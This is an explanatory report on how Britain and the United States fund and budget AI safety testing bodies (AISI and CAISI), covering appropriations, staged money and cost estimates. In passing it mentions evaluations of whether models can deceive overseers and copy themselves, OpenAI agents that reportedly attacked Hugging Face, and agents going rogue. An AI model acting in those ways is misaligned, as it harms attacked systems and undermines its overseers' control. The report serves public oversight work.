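# Public funding for AI safety research and evaluation: budgets, procurement, and staged release of money

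## What are governments paying for, and how does public money reach it?

Public funding for AI safety research and evaluation is the money governments spend to find out what advanced AI systems can do, what could go wrong with them, and how to prevent it. Advanced systems are the most capable ones of the day, mostly the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

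On 24 October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that concern about AI had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. A government that commits a large sum to such a young field has to do so before anyone knows the full cost, so the money is often released in stages, with outsiders checking the costs along the way. Supporters think this holds spending to account, while sceptics suspect that it makes a large commitment look prudent too early. Which of them is right depends partly on what the money buys and what a figure like £120 million refers to.

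### Research, testing, and what testing needs

The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, defined AI safety in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or everybody. AI safety research is work that produces knowledge or methods for this purpose. DSIT's examples include techniques for finding bias in training data, secure ways to adjust a model using sensitive data, and studies of why evaluators underestimate what a system can do. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposed a more ambitious project, an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project for interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings.

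Model evaluation is narrower and involves systematically assessing a particular system's safety-relevant properties. Evaluators might check whether it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them, or whether it can deceive the people overseeing it and copy itself elsewhere. DSIT also listed harms such as bias and psychological damage, which evaluators may have to study after release, using usage data and incident reports. The 2023 plan did not give the institute the power to pass or fail a model, certify it as safe or decide on its release. An evaluation therefore gives a government information, and any protection depends on somebody acting on it. The information also goes out of date, because new models need new tests. WAM reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*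 (2026) that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models in October 2026.

Both activities depend on evaluation infrastructure: the staff, computing power, test suites, secure facilities and model access needed to test advanced systems. DSIT promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers including Isambard-AI in Bristol. Secure facilities are harder to obtain. According to IFP, by mid-2025 no AI training centre had reached the fourth level of a security standard proposed in 2024 by RAND, a research organisation. A data centre at that level could withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. IFP wanted the US Department of Defense to build a research cluster where academics and start-ups could test defences.

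A government cannot simply buy model access as it can the other items on the list, because the developer has to agree to let testers use the model.

Research, evaluation and infrastructure overlap in practice. A test suite, for example, begins as research and becomes infrastructure once others rely on it. But the costs of the three are spread differently over time. A government can fund research grant by grant. Evaluation is closer to a running cost, because every new model needs evaluating. Most of the spending on computers and secure buildings comes before the first test.

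### The arguments for public money, and against it

The economic argument starts from public goods, which anyone can use once they exist. A company that discovers a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models captures only part of the benefit if its competitors can copy the method, so it invests less than the method is worth to society. IFP adds that leading AI companies have reasons to prevent misuse of their models, but a serious misuse would hurt the public far more than the company, so private spending may stop well short of the sensible level. IFP's clearest example is Nvidia, which has strong reasons to make its chips fast but little reason to make them harder to smuggle.

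Another reason for public funding is independent testing. When Britain founded its institute, the companies that built the most advanced models ran most of the evaluations of them, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The companies' safety research also followed no common standard. DSIT wanted a tester free of commercial pressure. It also argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This argument seems stronger than the others, because a tester who does not know the secret step in making a weapon cannot tell whether a model has got it right, and more private money would not change that.

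The case against starts from the fact that the companies have the models and much of the talent. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that the institute's work would depend on access to the companies' systems, which then rested on pledges. A tester that needs the tested company's permission is only partly independent. Money does not remove this dependence and can deepen it. In October 2026 Britain announced a biosecurity programme for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their systems), according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry body techUK, puts the public contribution at £165 million. If the credits are counted at face value, the companies may contribute more than the state.

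Economists would also worry that public funding could crowd out private funding. If a company would have paid for a piece of work anyway, public money replaces private money and total spending stays the same. Something similar happens when a government and a company compete for the same few specialists, because salaries rise but the amount of research may not increase.

The risk that public money pays for work companies would have funded anyway probably varies with the work. It is greatest for research that also improves the product, since a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is easier to sell. It is small for classified testing and for checks that are valuable only because someone other than the developer runs them. DSIT responded by limiting the institute to research that others could not or did not take forward. That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because only the companies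 know what they would have funded. On balance, the case for public money looks stronger for independent testing than for safety research in general.

### From authorisation to outlay in the United States

An American programme usually begins with an authorisation act, in which Congress sets up the programme and its terms. The act may include a sum that is "authorized to be appropriated", but this phrase provides no money. Funding has to come from a later law, the appropriation act, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains in its guide to budget terms. Congress can also fund a programme it never separately authorised.

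An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is legal permission to make commitments. Congress votes on budget authority, not directly on spending. The White House budget office then divides the authority, usually by quarter, so that agencies do not run out before the year ends. When an agency signs a contract or awards a grant, it incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. The payment itself is an outlay.

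According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), agencies' authority to obligate money for running costs typically lasts one fiscal year, while authority for construction and some research lasts several years or has no end date. Any money an agency has not obligated in time expires, but obligated money generally remains available to pay the bills for five more years.

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House expected to pay out 78 per cent of its proposed new spending authority within the year ($6,526 billion of $8,346 billion). Benefits such as Social Security raise that average because they are paid almost at once, while large contracts take longer to pay out.

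Major procurement and construction projects are also subject to a rule called full funding. Agencies must generally request enough budget authority in the first year to complete an economically useful segment of the project, even if they will commit the money over several years. The White House explains that an agency could otherwise spend money on a project with no certainty of finishing it, and leave the remaining bills to later budgets. An agency that wants to fund a computing cluster in parts must therefore divide it so that each part is useful on its own.

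Since 1977 Congress has enacted every regular appropriation on time for only three fiscal years. In other years it has usually passed a continuing resolution, which typically keeps funding at the previous year's level, so a newly announced programme can begin its first year with no new money. Congress can also cancel funding it has already approved, as it did in 2025 when it cancelled $9.4 billion at the President's request.

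### From spending review to departmental limit in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the process starts with a spending review, in which the Treasury (the finance ministry) agrees budgets with each department for several years. The main control on spending is the Departmental Expenditure Limit (DEL), which has a resource part for day-to-day costs and a capital part for investment, including research and development. The 2025 review set resource budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30.

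These figures are plans, and Parliament still has to authorise the spending one year at a time. Each department presents an Estimate, which requests legal authority to use resources and draw cash in the financial year from April to March, as HM Treasury explains in *HMT Main Estimates*. The government put the 2026-27 Estimates to the House of Commons on 29 April 2026. MPs approve Estimates by a resolution, but the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, notes that this has only political force. An Act must follow, and UK Parliament's *Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2026* dates from 15 July, more than three months into the financial year. Until then, departments spent from an advance called the Vote on Account, normally 45 per cent of the previous year's amounts.

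Supplementary Estimates revise the totals towards the end of the year, sometimes substantially. In one recent round, they raised planned day-to-day spending across government by 6.8 per cent, or £36.9 billion, according to the Hansard Society.

AISI is a small part of DSIT's budget. In its memorandum to Parliament on the year's Estimate, DSIT (2026) listed £60 million for the institute's research and development in 2026-27, in a table it described as context rather than a firm spending commitment. Parliament votes on the department's totals, including a capital limit of £15.2 billion, of which £60 million is about 0.4 per cent. Ministers can move money between activities within the limits during the year, unless the Treasury has ring-fenced it.

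### How £100 million becomes £20 million

The Straits Times reported the new £120 million for AISI but did not say what period it covers. If it all arrived in one year, it would triple the institute's £60 million research budget. Spread evenly over four years, it would increase that budget by half. Any part meant for 2026-27 would have to fit within spending limits Parliament has already approved or wait for a Supplementary Estimate.

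An invented example shows how much the figures for one programme can differ. A minister announces "£100 million for AI testing" over four years, and the department plans to spend £20 million, £25 million, £30 million and £25 million in successive years. Of the total, £30 million was already in the testing body's plans. (In a real case, techUK observed that the 2026 Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology.) In the first year the testing body signs contracts worth £14 million, but some of the computers arrive late, and by the end of March suppliers have delivered and been paid for only £9 million of work.

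| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| £100 million | The announced total, over four years |
| £70 million | The part that earlier plans did not already include |
| £20 million | The budget for the current year |
| £14 million | Contracts signed by the end of the year |
| £9 million | Work delivered and paid for by the end of the year |

All of these numbers are accurate, and a press release, a parliamentary answer and an auditor's report could each use a different one. The remaining £80 million depends on votes that Parliament has not yet held.

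British budgets have no exact equivalent of the American obligation. They broadly count spending when the work happens, so the department has underspent by £11 million. It loses whatever part of that the Treasury doesn't let it carry forward. The Treasury let DSIT, for example, move £34.3 million for a rural mobile network from 2025-26 into 2026-27. An American agency with one-year authority and the same figures in dollars would keep the $14 million it had obligated and lose only the other $6 million.

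### The vocabulary of staged money

A stage is a part of the work with its own purpose and end point, such as a pilot that tests two models before a programme takes on twenty. In a staged budget, the funder pays out the money in successive parts, called tranches. The four yearly sums in the invented programme are tranches.

A gate is a point at which a named authority decides, using stated criteria, whether to release, change or stop the next part of the money. The budget would be gated if, for example, the Treasury held back the third year's £30 million until the testers had shown that they could evaluate a new model within a set time and cost. Parliament's annual vote is not a gate, because MPs do not normally state in advance what a programme must achieve to receive its next year's money.

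A milestone payment goes to a supplier or grantee for delivering a defined result. For example, a contractor might receive £2 million when it hands over a working test suite. Milestone payments apply within a single contract or grant, whereas a gate is a decision on whether the programme gets its next tranche of money.

An independent cost review is an outside check of a programme's own cost estimate, and it may or may not produce a new figure. An independent cost estimate is a full costing done by people outside the programme team.

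## What do governments spend today, and on what conditions?

Britain plans to spend £60 million on AISI in 2026-27, and the United States runs CAISI on roughly $10 million a year. Ministers, newspapers and campaigners also quote £66 million, £120 million and £240 million for the British institute, and between $11 million and $100 million for the American centre. These figures differ because some cover one year and others several, and because some are proposals that no legislature has approved.

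### AISI before the October announcement

In its October 2025 research and development plan, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, up to 2029-30. These figures are a better guide to the institute's ordinary annual cost than the initial £100 million with which the British government launched the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, because that was start-up money for a new body.

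Those four years add up to £240 million, the sum the government had announced for the institute in the 2025 Spending Review. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. DSIT noted that the £240 million was meant to "maintain current operations". In cash terms, the institute's budget falls by 9 per cent between 2025-26 and 2026-27, then stays flat. If inflation runs at 2 per cent, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026-27.

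Other parts of DSIT's research budget did better than AISI. The department's total R&D budget grows in real terms over the same four years. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, rises from £220 million to £400 million a year. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, receives £558 million over the period, more than twice as much as AISI. In 2025, the government planned to keep the institute running but not to expand it as the models it tests grow.

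The £66 million is still cited as AISI's yearly budget. A commentary in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, called AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, and cited both the £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million. Both figures are real, but the £240 million starts the year after the £66 million ends. Four years at £66 million would total £264 million, which is £24 million more than DSIT planned.

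### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, gives no period for AISI's additional £120 million. But it does give one for the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs and growth and will receive £23 million "over the next three years".

A reasonable guess is that the £120 million also covers the three remaining years of DSIT's plan, from 2027-28 to 2029-30. AISI would then get £100 million a year, which is £40 million, or two-thirds, more than planned. The guess could easily be wrong, and if the government intends all the money for 2027-28, the budget would drop back to £60 million in 2028-29. The difference matters most for hiring, since a specialist who gives up a company salary will want to know whether the post will exist in three years.

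The money is almost certainly new for AISI, though it may not be for other budgets. HM Treasury called it additional, and the £240 million was already in DSIT's plan. techUK also described the Budget's funding for AI security and cyber defence as new money. techUK had lobbied for a larger AISI budget and had reason to be pleased, but its remark about the repackaged quantum money makes its judgement on AI security more credible.

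It is less certain whether the £120 million is new money for DSIT and the taxpayer. If the department has to find some of it by trimming other programmes, that part will increase AISI's budget but not total public spending on research. A revised DSIT plan would show whether this is happening and when the money is due, since it would list AISI's funding by year next to everyone else's.

### The rest of the security package

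AISI's £120 million is part of a security package that techUK puts at more than £415 million. The largest item is the £165 million biosecurity initiative, with £100 million for the new laboratory and £65 million for medical countermeasures and better surveillance of biological threats. HM Treasury also announced £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

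Only £120 million of the £415 million package, or 29 per cent, goes to a body whose main job is to find out what AI models can do. The biosecurity and cyber money mostly pays for using AI to defend against attackers, though the whole package qualifies as AI safety on a generous reading of DSIT's definition.

Some other items in the Budget were borderline. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It also reported £154 million for strengthening cyber defences. That figure may overlap with the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the infrastructure centre, so adding it to the £415 million could count some money twice.

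A UK government scheme that buys research from British companies will also cover AI security and assurance (checks on whether a system is safe and works as claimed). HM Treasury announced £60 million for the scheme, while techUK lists £80 million after the Budget. techUK complained that the government's plan for developing independent third-party assurance still has no dedicated funding. This is surprising because independent checking was one of the better arguments for public money.

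### CAISI's $10 million, $11 million and $15 million

Congress gave NIST $10 million in fiscal year 2024 to set up the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent that year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The centre received $10 million again in each of the next two years, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its funding has not grown under either of the two presidents since it opened.

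For fiscal 2026, Congress's negotiators expect NIST to spend up to $10 million on CAISI, but they do not require it to spend that much. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators explain how they expect agencies to use the money. They set a floor of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, but a ceiling of "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more money for NIST, describes the $10 million as allocated to the centre without mentioning that it is a ceiling.

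Two other figures for CAISI's current budget don't match. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from June, lists the centre's existing budget as $11.0 million. IFP, which thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, put the centre's "current operational budget" at $15 million.

The figures probably measure different things. Congress's $10 million is a limit on one source of money for one year. An operating budget can also include money left over from earlier years, staff whom NIST pays out of its other laboratory funds, and payments from other agencies for work done for them. Any of these could explain the $5 million difference, but it is unclear which does. The $10 million figure is better for comparing what governments have committed, because it is what Congress provided. IFP's $15 million may be closer to what the centre can actually spend.

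### The bill for $20 million and the amendment for $100 million

CAISI is not established in statute. H.R. 9363, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, would write it into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation does not provide money, so CAISI could still receive only $10 million if the bill became law.

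At the committee session, Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" for the number of duties the centre would have, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" and that he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, again because nobody knew the right number.

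This is prudent to some extent, but the $20 million figure is no better supported than the $100 million one, and the bill would set it for six years. Politics may also have played a part. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher level but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill", while Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. Neither Roll Call nor FedScoop mentions a plan for an independent cost estimate, which would be the obvious way to find the number everyone said was missing.

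Pressure for more money grew within weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the centre's work was urgent. He told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the centre would really need closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said the difficulty was recruitment, since people able to test these models can earn far more in private companies. He wanted the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

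The committee also voted 29-0 for a separate Obernolte bill on evaluation infrastructure, broadly defined. The bill would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme begun in 2024 that gives academics computing power, data and software they could not otherwise afford.

### What Congress has enacted for fiscal 2027

The White House asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's slides. That is $8 million above the yearly level in H.R. 9363. NIST's reasons for the increase were faster AI innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, and they did not mention safety. A centre funded for those reasons may not spend the extra $17 million on the tests that worry Obernolte.

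The increase would also come from a shrinking NIST budget. NIST's laboratory programmes received $843.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the White House asked for $729.2 million for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). If CAISI borrows staff and equipment from the rest of NIST, as its $15 million operating budget might suggest, cuts to the laboratories could offset part of its increase.

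The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 12 November. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate sum for CAISI. Figures for a centre this small normally appear in the explanatory statement, as the $10 million did in fiscal 2026. Any figure there is a proposal until both chambers pass the same bill.

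By early December, the only fiscal 2027 money Congress had provided came through a continuing resolution. The House cleared it on 1 September (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and it runs until 11 December. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to a law firm's briefing, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

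Another delay looks likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House budget office was preparing for a second stopgap, running to 31 March 2027. The office had sent Congress a list of programmes that should get more than last year's funding in the meantime. Akin names several of them, including the Artemis moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but does not name CAISI.

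A stopgap to the end of March would limit CAISI to about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. If Congress then approved the full $28 million, the centre would have six months to spend more than $20 million, presumably mostly on new staff, who Kratsios says are very hard to hire. Democrats will control Congress from January and may well want different amounts.

### The budgets side by side

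| Sum | Period | Standing in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: £66 million | 2025-26 | Allocation for a year that has ended | DSIT |
| AISI: £60 million a year, £240 million in all | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Departmental plan, under yearly votes on DSIT's totals | DSIT |
| AISI: additional £120 million | Not stated | Announced with the October 2026 Budget | HM Treasury |
| CAISI: up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated, and the basis for the current stopgap | Federal Budget IQ |
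| CAISI: $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | White House request | NIST |
| CAISI: $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved in June | Roll Call |
| CAISI: $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Amendment that Obernolte withdrew | Roll Call |

AISI's £60 million was worth about $80 million at the late-October exchange rate, roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million. The true gap is probably smaller, because AISI does much of its research in-house, while NIST spreads its AI work across several programmes, including CAISI. AISI's figure is only about one and a half times the $55 million that Congress set aside for all AI work at NIST. But much of that $55 million pays for general measurement science rather than the narrower job of testing the most advanced models, so the fair ratio is somewhere between the two.

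Other governments' budgets are harder to compare with these two. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year if the government spreads it evenly. The European Union's AI Office both enforces the EU's AI Act and evaluates models, so its budget covers regulation as well as testing. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia also have institutes. If Mint's ranking is correct, each of them spends less than AISI on testing, but the ranking comes from one line in a newspaper commentary, which is weak evidence.

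These public budgets are small compared with what the companies spend. CNA reported that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. AISI's £60 million and CAISI's $10 million total about $90 million, which is less than three days of those expenses. Most of Anthropic's costs presumably go to building and running its models, so the comparison doesn't show how much companies spend on safety, but it does indicate the scale of the activity that public testers are trying to follow.

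### What releases the money

AISI has a multi-year settlement, which in theory lets it plan to 2030, though Parliament still votes on DSIT's totals each year. But DSIT described the figures in its plan as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years, reallocate it where a programme underspends, and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected".

The power to deprioritise comes closest to a gate, but DSIT set no criteria for AISI's line in the plan and no date for applying any. AISI could therefore lose money, or keep it for four years, regardless of its results. HM Treasury said the extra £120 million would mainly pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards, but so far it has named no result that would release or stop part of the money.

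DSIT's plan also includes a payment that does depend on a defined event. The Met Office's budget rises from £327 million in 2026-27 to £456 million in 2027-28, then falls to £337 million the year after, because a milestone payment is due on its contract for a new supercomputer. The supplier has to meet the milestone to be paid, and the government has to provide the money if it does.

CAISI has no multi-year settlement and depends on an annual vote. Congress can stop the money every year, but in practice a continuing resolution renews it at the previous year's rate regardless of what the centre has achieved. The centre's performance in 2026 would therefore not have affected its budget at the start of fiscal 2027.

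CAISI also has the same reporting duties as every other agency in its spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* would again require agencies to notify the committee immediately of any programme cost overrun above 10 per cent. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, would review grants and contracts. The overrun rule suits projects such as satellites, which have an approved estimate to exceed. CAISI works to a fixed yearly allowance, so it can hardly overrun. The more likely problem is that it spends the full $10 million and tests too little, which would not trigger the duty to notify.

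In the same round of bills, the Senate committee proposed a much firmer condition for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is replacing its electronic health records. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization* reports that the committee wants to withhold a quarter of the programme's fiscal 2027 money, about $1.03 billion, until the department sends Congress updated lifetime cost estimates for the system, a schedule for every site, a certification of service levels and details of any harm to patients.

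Even this proposal only partly makes the money conditional, because the department would get it by submitting the report, whatever the report contained. The amount held back is about a hundred times CAISI's yearly budget. The proposal also came late. In August the department had already raised the ceiling on its main contract from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion, and in November lawmakers were still calling for an independent cost estimate.

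## How much would a larger programme cost, and how reliable are the estimates?

Outside groups have tried to provide the cost estimate that Congress lacked when it considered CAISI's budget. IFP's estimate is $84 million a year or more. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger centre called CAISI+, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. How far a government should trust these figures depends mostly on how they were estimated.

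### Four ways to estimate a cost

A bottom-up estimate divides the work into parts, prices each part and adds up the results. For a testing body, the estimator would multiply the number of evaluators by the cost of employing each one, then add the cost of computers, buildings and contractors. Anyone who disagrees with the total can see which line to challenge. But estimators can price only the parts they have thought of, and leaving parts out usually makes the estimate too low.

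An estimate by analogy takes the actual cost of a similar programme and adjusts for the differences. For CAISI, the obvious comparison is AISI, which costs about $80 million a year. That figure would need adjusting for AISI's in-house research and for any difference in pay between British and American specialists. Each adjustment is a judgement, and with only one comparison the errors cannot cancel out.

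A statistical estimate, often called parametric, fits an equation to data on many past programmes, relating cost to something measurable, such as the weight of a satellite. The estimator then uses the equation to predict the new programme's cost. For AI testing, the equation might include a fixed cost for the institute and a further cost for each model it tests. Nobody can fit that equation well yet, because there are only a handful of institutes and the oldest dates from 2023.

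In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how much each one overran its estimate, and applies those overruns to the new estimate. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the method from an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how comparable projects turned out. Unlike an analogy, which uses another programme's cost, the method uses the errors in earlier estimates. It can therefore allow for parts of the new project that nobody has thought of, because past overruns include the cost of things that earlier planners left out.

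### What a credible estimate requires

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) that many agencies follow. Under the guide, an estimate should be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. A comprehensive estimate covers the whole life of a programme, including running costs and closure. A well-documented one lets someone unfamiliar with the programme reproduce the figure from its sources. An accurate one is not biased high or low, allows for inflation, and is updated as real costs come in.

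GAO calls a cost estimate credible only if it has passed specific checks. The estimators must change one assumption at a time to see which ones move the total (sensitivity analysis), then work out a range that reflects the uncertainty in all the assumptions together. GAO also expects them to check the largest items by a different method and to compare the result with an independent cost estimate. An estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, but its readers will know how far off it could be.

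Estimators usually produce the range by simulation. They give each uncertain item a spread of possible values, draw one value for each, add up the total and repeat this thousands of times. The estimate at 80 per cent confidence is the amount that 80 per cent of the simulated totals do not exceed. The costs of different items often rise or fall together. If specialists' pay rises, for example, every team in a testing institute costs more. Estimators who ignore this get a range that is too narrow.

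Reference class forecasting gives a range more directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a department's bottom-up estimate for a secure testing facility is £50 million, and that similar projects overran by 20 per cent at the median and by 70 per cent at the 80th percentile. A budget of £60 million would give the department an even chance of staying within it, and £85 million would give it a four-in-five chance. With the larger budget, the department would have at least £25 million left over half the time, and would still run out one time in five.

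The estimate depends heavily on which projects count as similar. If the department compared the facility with ordinary laboratory refurbishments that had overrun by 5 per cent at the median and 20 per cent at the 80th percentile, the two estimates would be £52.5 million and £60 million. Few governments have built a data centre that could keep out a hostile state's best hackers, so the choice of comparison group would be partly a guess. Officials who want a low estimate could easily get one by choosing projects with small overruns.

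The method also works better for buildings and computer systems than for salaries. An institute like CAISI has a fixed yearly budget, so when its planners underestimate a job, the result is unfinished work rather than overspending. If they expected ten people to build a test suite in a year and the job needed seventeen, the institute would stay within budget but finish the suite late.

### IFP's $84 million, line by line

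IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. It collected the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the centre and sorted them into four groups. It then estimated the staff required for each group by speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. The estimate is therefore bottom-up, with headcounts based partly on analogy.

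The most important assumption is the cost of each post. IFP started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. It derived the multiplier from NIST's accounts. This gives about $350,000 a year per post, so the $52 million for the four groups of work would pay for roughly 150 people.

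In the table, the four groups are IFP's figures. The lines under the subtotal come from applying IFP's stated percentages and staffing ratios.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
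| Subtotal | 52.0 |
| Leadership and support, at one post for every six to ten others | 5.2 to 8.7 |
| Other overheads, at 10 per cent of staff costs | 5.7 to 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants, at 10 per cent of staff costs and overheads | 6.3 to 6.7 |
| Computing, at 8 per cent of staff costs and overheads | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Total | 74 to 79 |

This is $5 million to $10 million less than $84 million. A larger leadership team than the ratios imply could account for the difference, and an auditor could check this in the spreadsheet IFP has put online. IFP is also inconsistent about whether $84 million is a minimum or a maximum. It writes that the centre needs "at least" that much in its summary, but "up to" that much in the heading of its cost appendix. In August 2026, IFP repeated the figure in a recommendation to Congress as "at least $84 million per year".

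IFP also gives a lower figure of $26 million for a "limited" CAISI. The two figures are for centres that would do different work, so they are not the ends of a range. The limited centre would run basic tests for weapons, cyber and foreign-influence risks, and would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. IFP gives no confidence level for either figure, so it is unclear how likely either centre would be to stay within its budget. The White House's request for fiscal 2027, which is $27 million according to IFP and $28 million according to NIST's slides, is close to the estimate for the limited centre.

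Nearly everything in the calculation is a multiple of headcount and pay, so if the average post cost $450,000, the total would rise from $84 million to $108 million. The computing budget is also tied to salaries, although the price of computing doesn't depend on civil service pay. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate understates the cost of senior researchers, who would have to earn more than the ordinary federal cap, and overstates the cost of administrators.

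IFP's $84 million estimate covers only the cost to CAISI, so the full cost to the taxpayer would be higher. The estimate leaves out a secure building and work that IFP expects others to do. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would probably help develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks. IFP assigns few staff to testing general capabilities because companies already do this well. It calls its staffing conservative because much of the research on hidden backdoors and on resisting attacks can happen outside government.

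IFP's weaker argument is that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. Testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it, so the cost doesn't rise with the size of the government's budget. AISI's budget is a more useful comparison, and IFP's $84 million is very close to it.

According to IFP's notes, the extra $5 million in its figure for CAISI's current budget comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The fund lent the centre $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

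### Secure facilities and the CAISI+ proposal

The Federation of American Scientists memo adds details that IFP leaves out. Its author, a fellow on a part-time policy programme, wanted CAISI+ to have 80 to 150 technical staff and its own computing cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. The cluster would be cut off from outside networks and protected to the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Some evaluations require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and storing them makes the tester a target for anyone who wants to steal the model.

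For comparison, the memo lists the £100 million with which Britain started its institute, the $200 million to $300 million a year it takes to run the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the $400 million to $600 million it takes to build a typical Department of Energy supercomputing facility. These comparisons vary greatly in quality. Oak Ridge's machines, for example, serve scientists in many fields, while CAISI+ would have a small cluster with exceptionally tight security.

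At an illustrative $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, or between 7 and 13 per cent of the total set-up cost. Most of the remaining money would presumably go on the building, its security and starting a new organisation. Those costs are harder to estimate from list prices.

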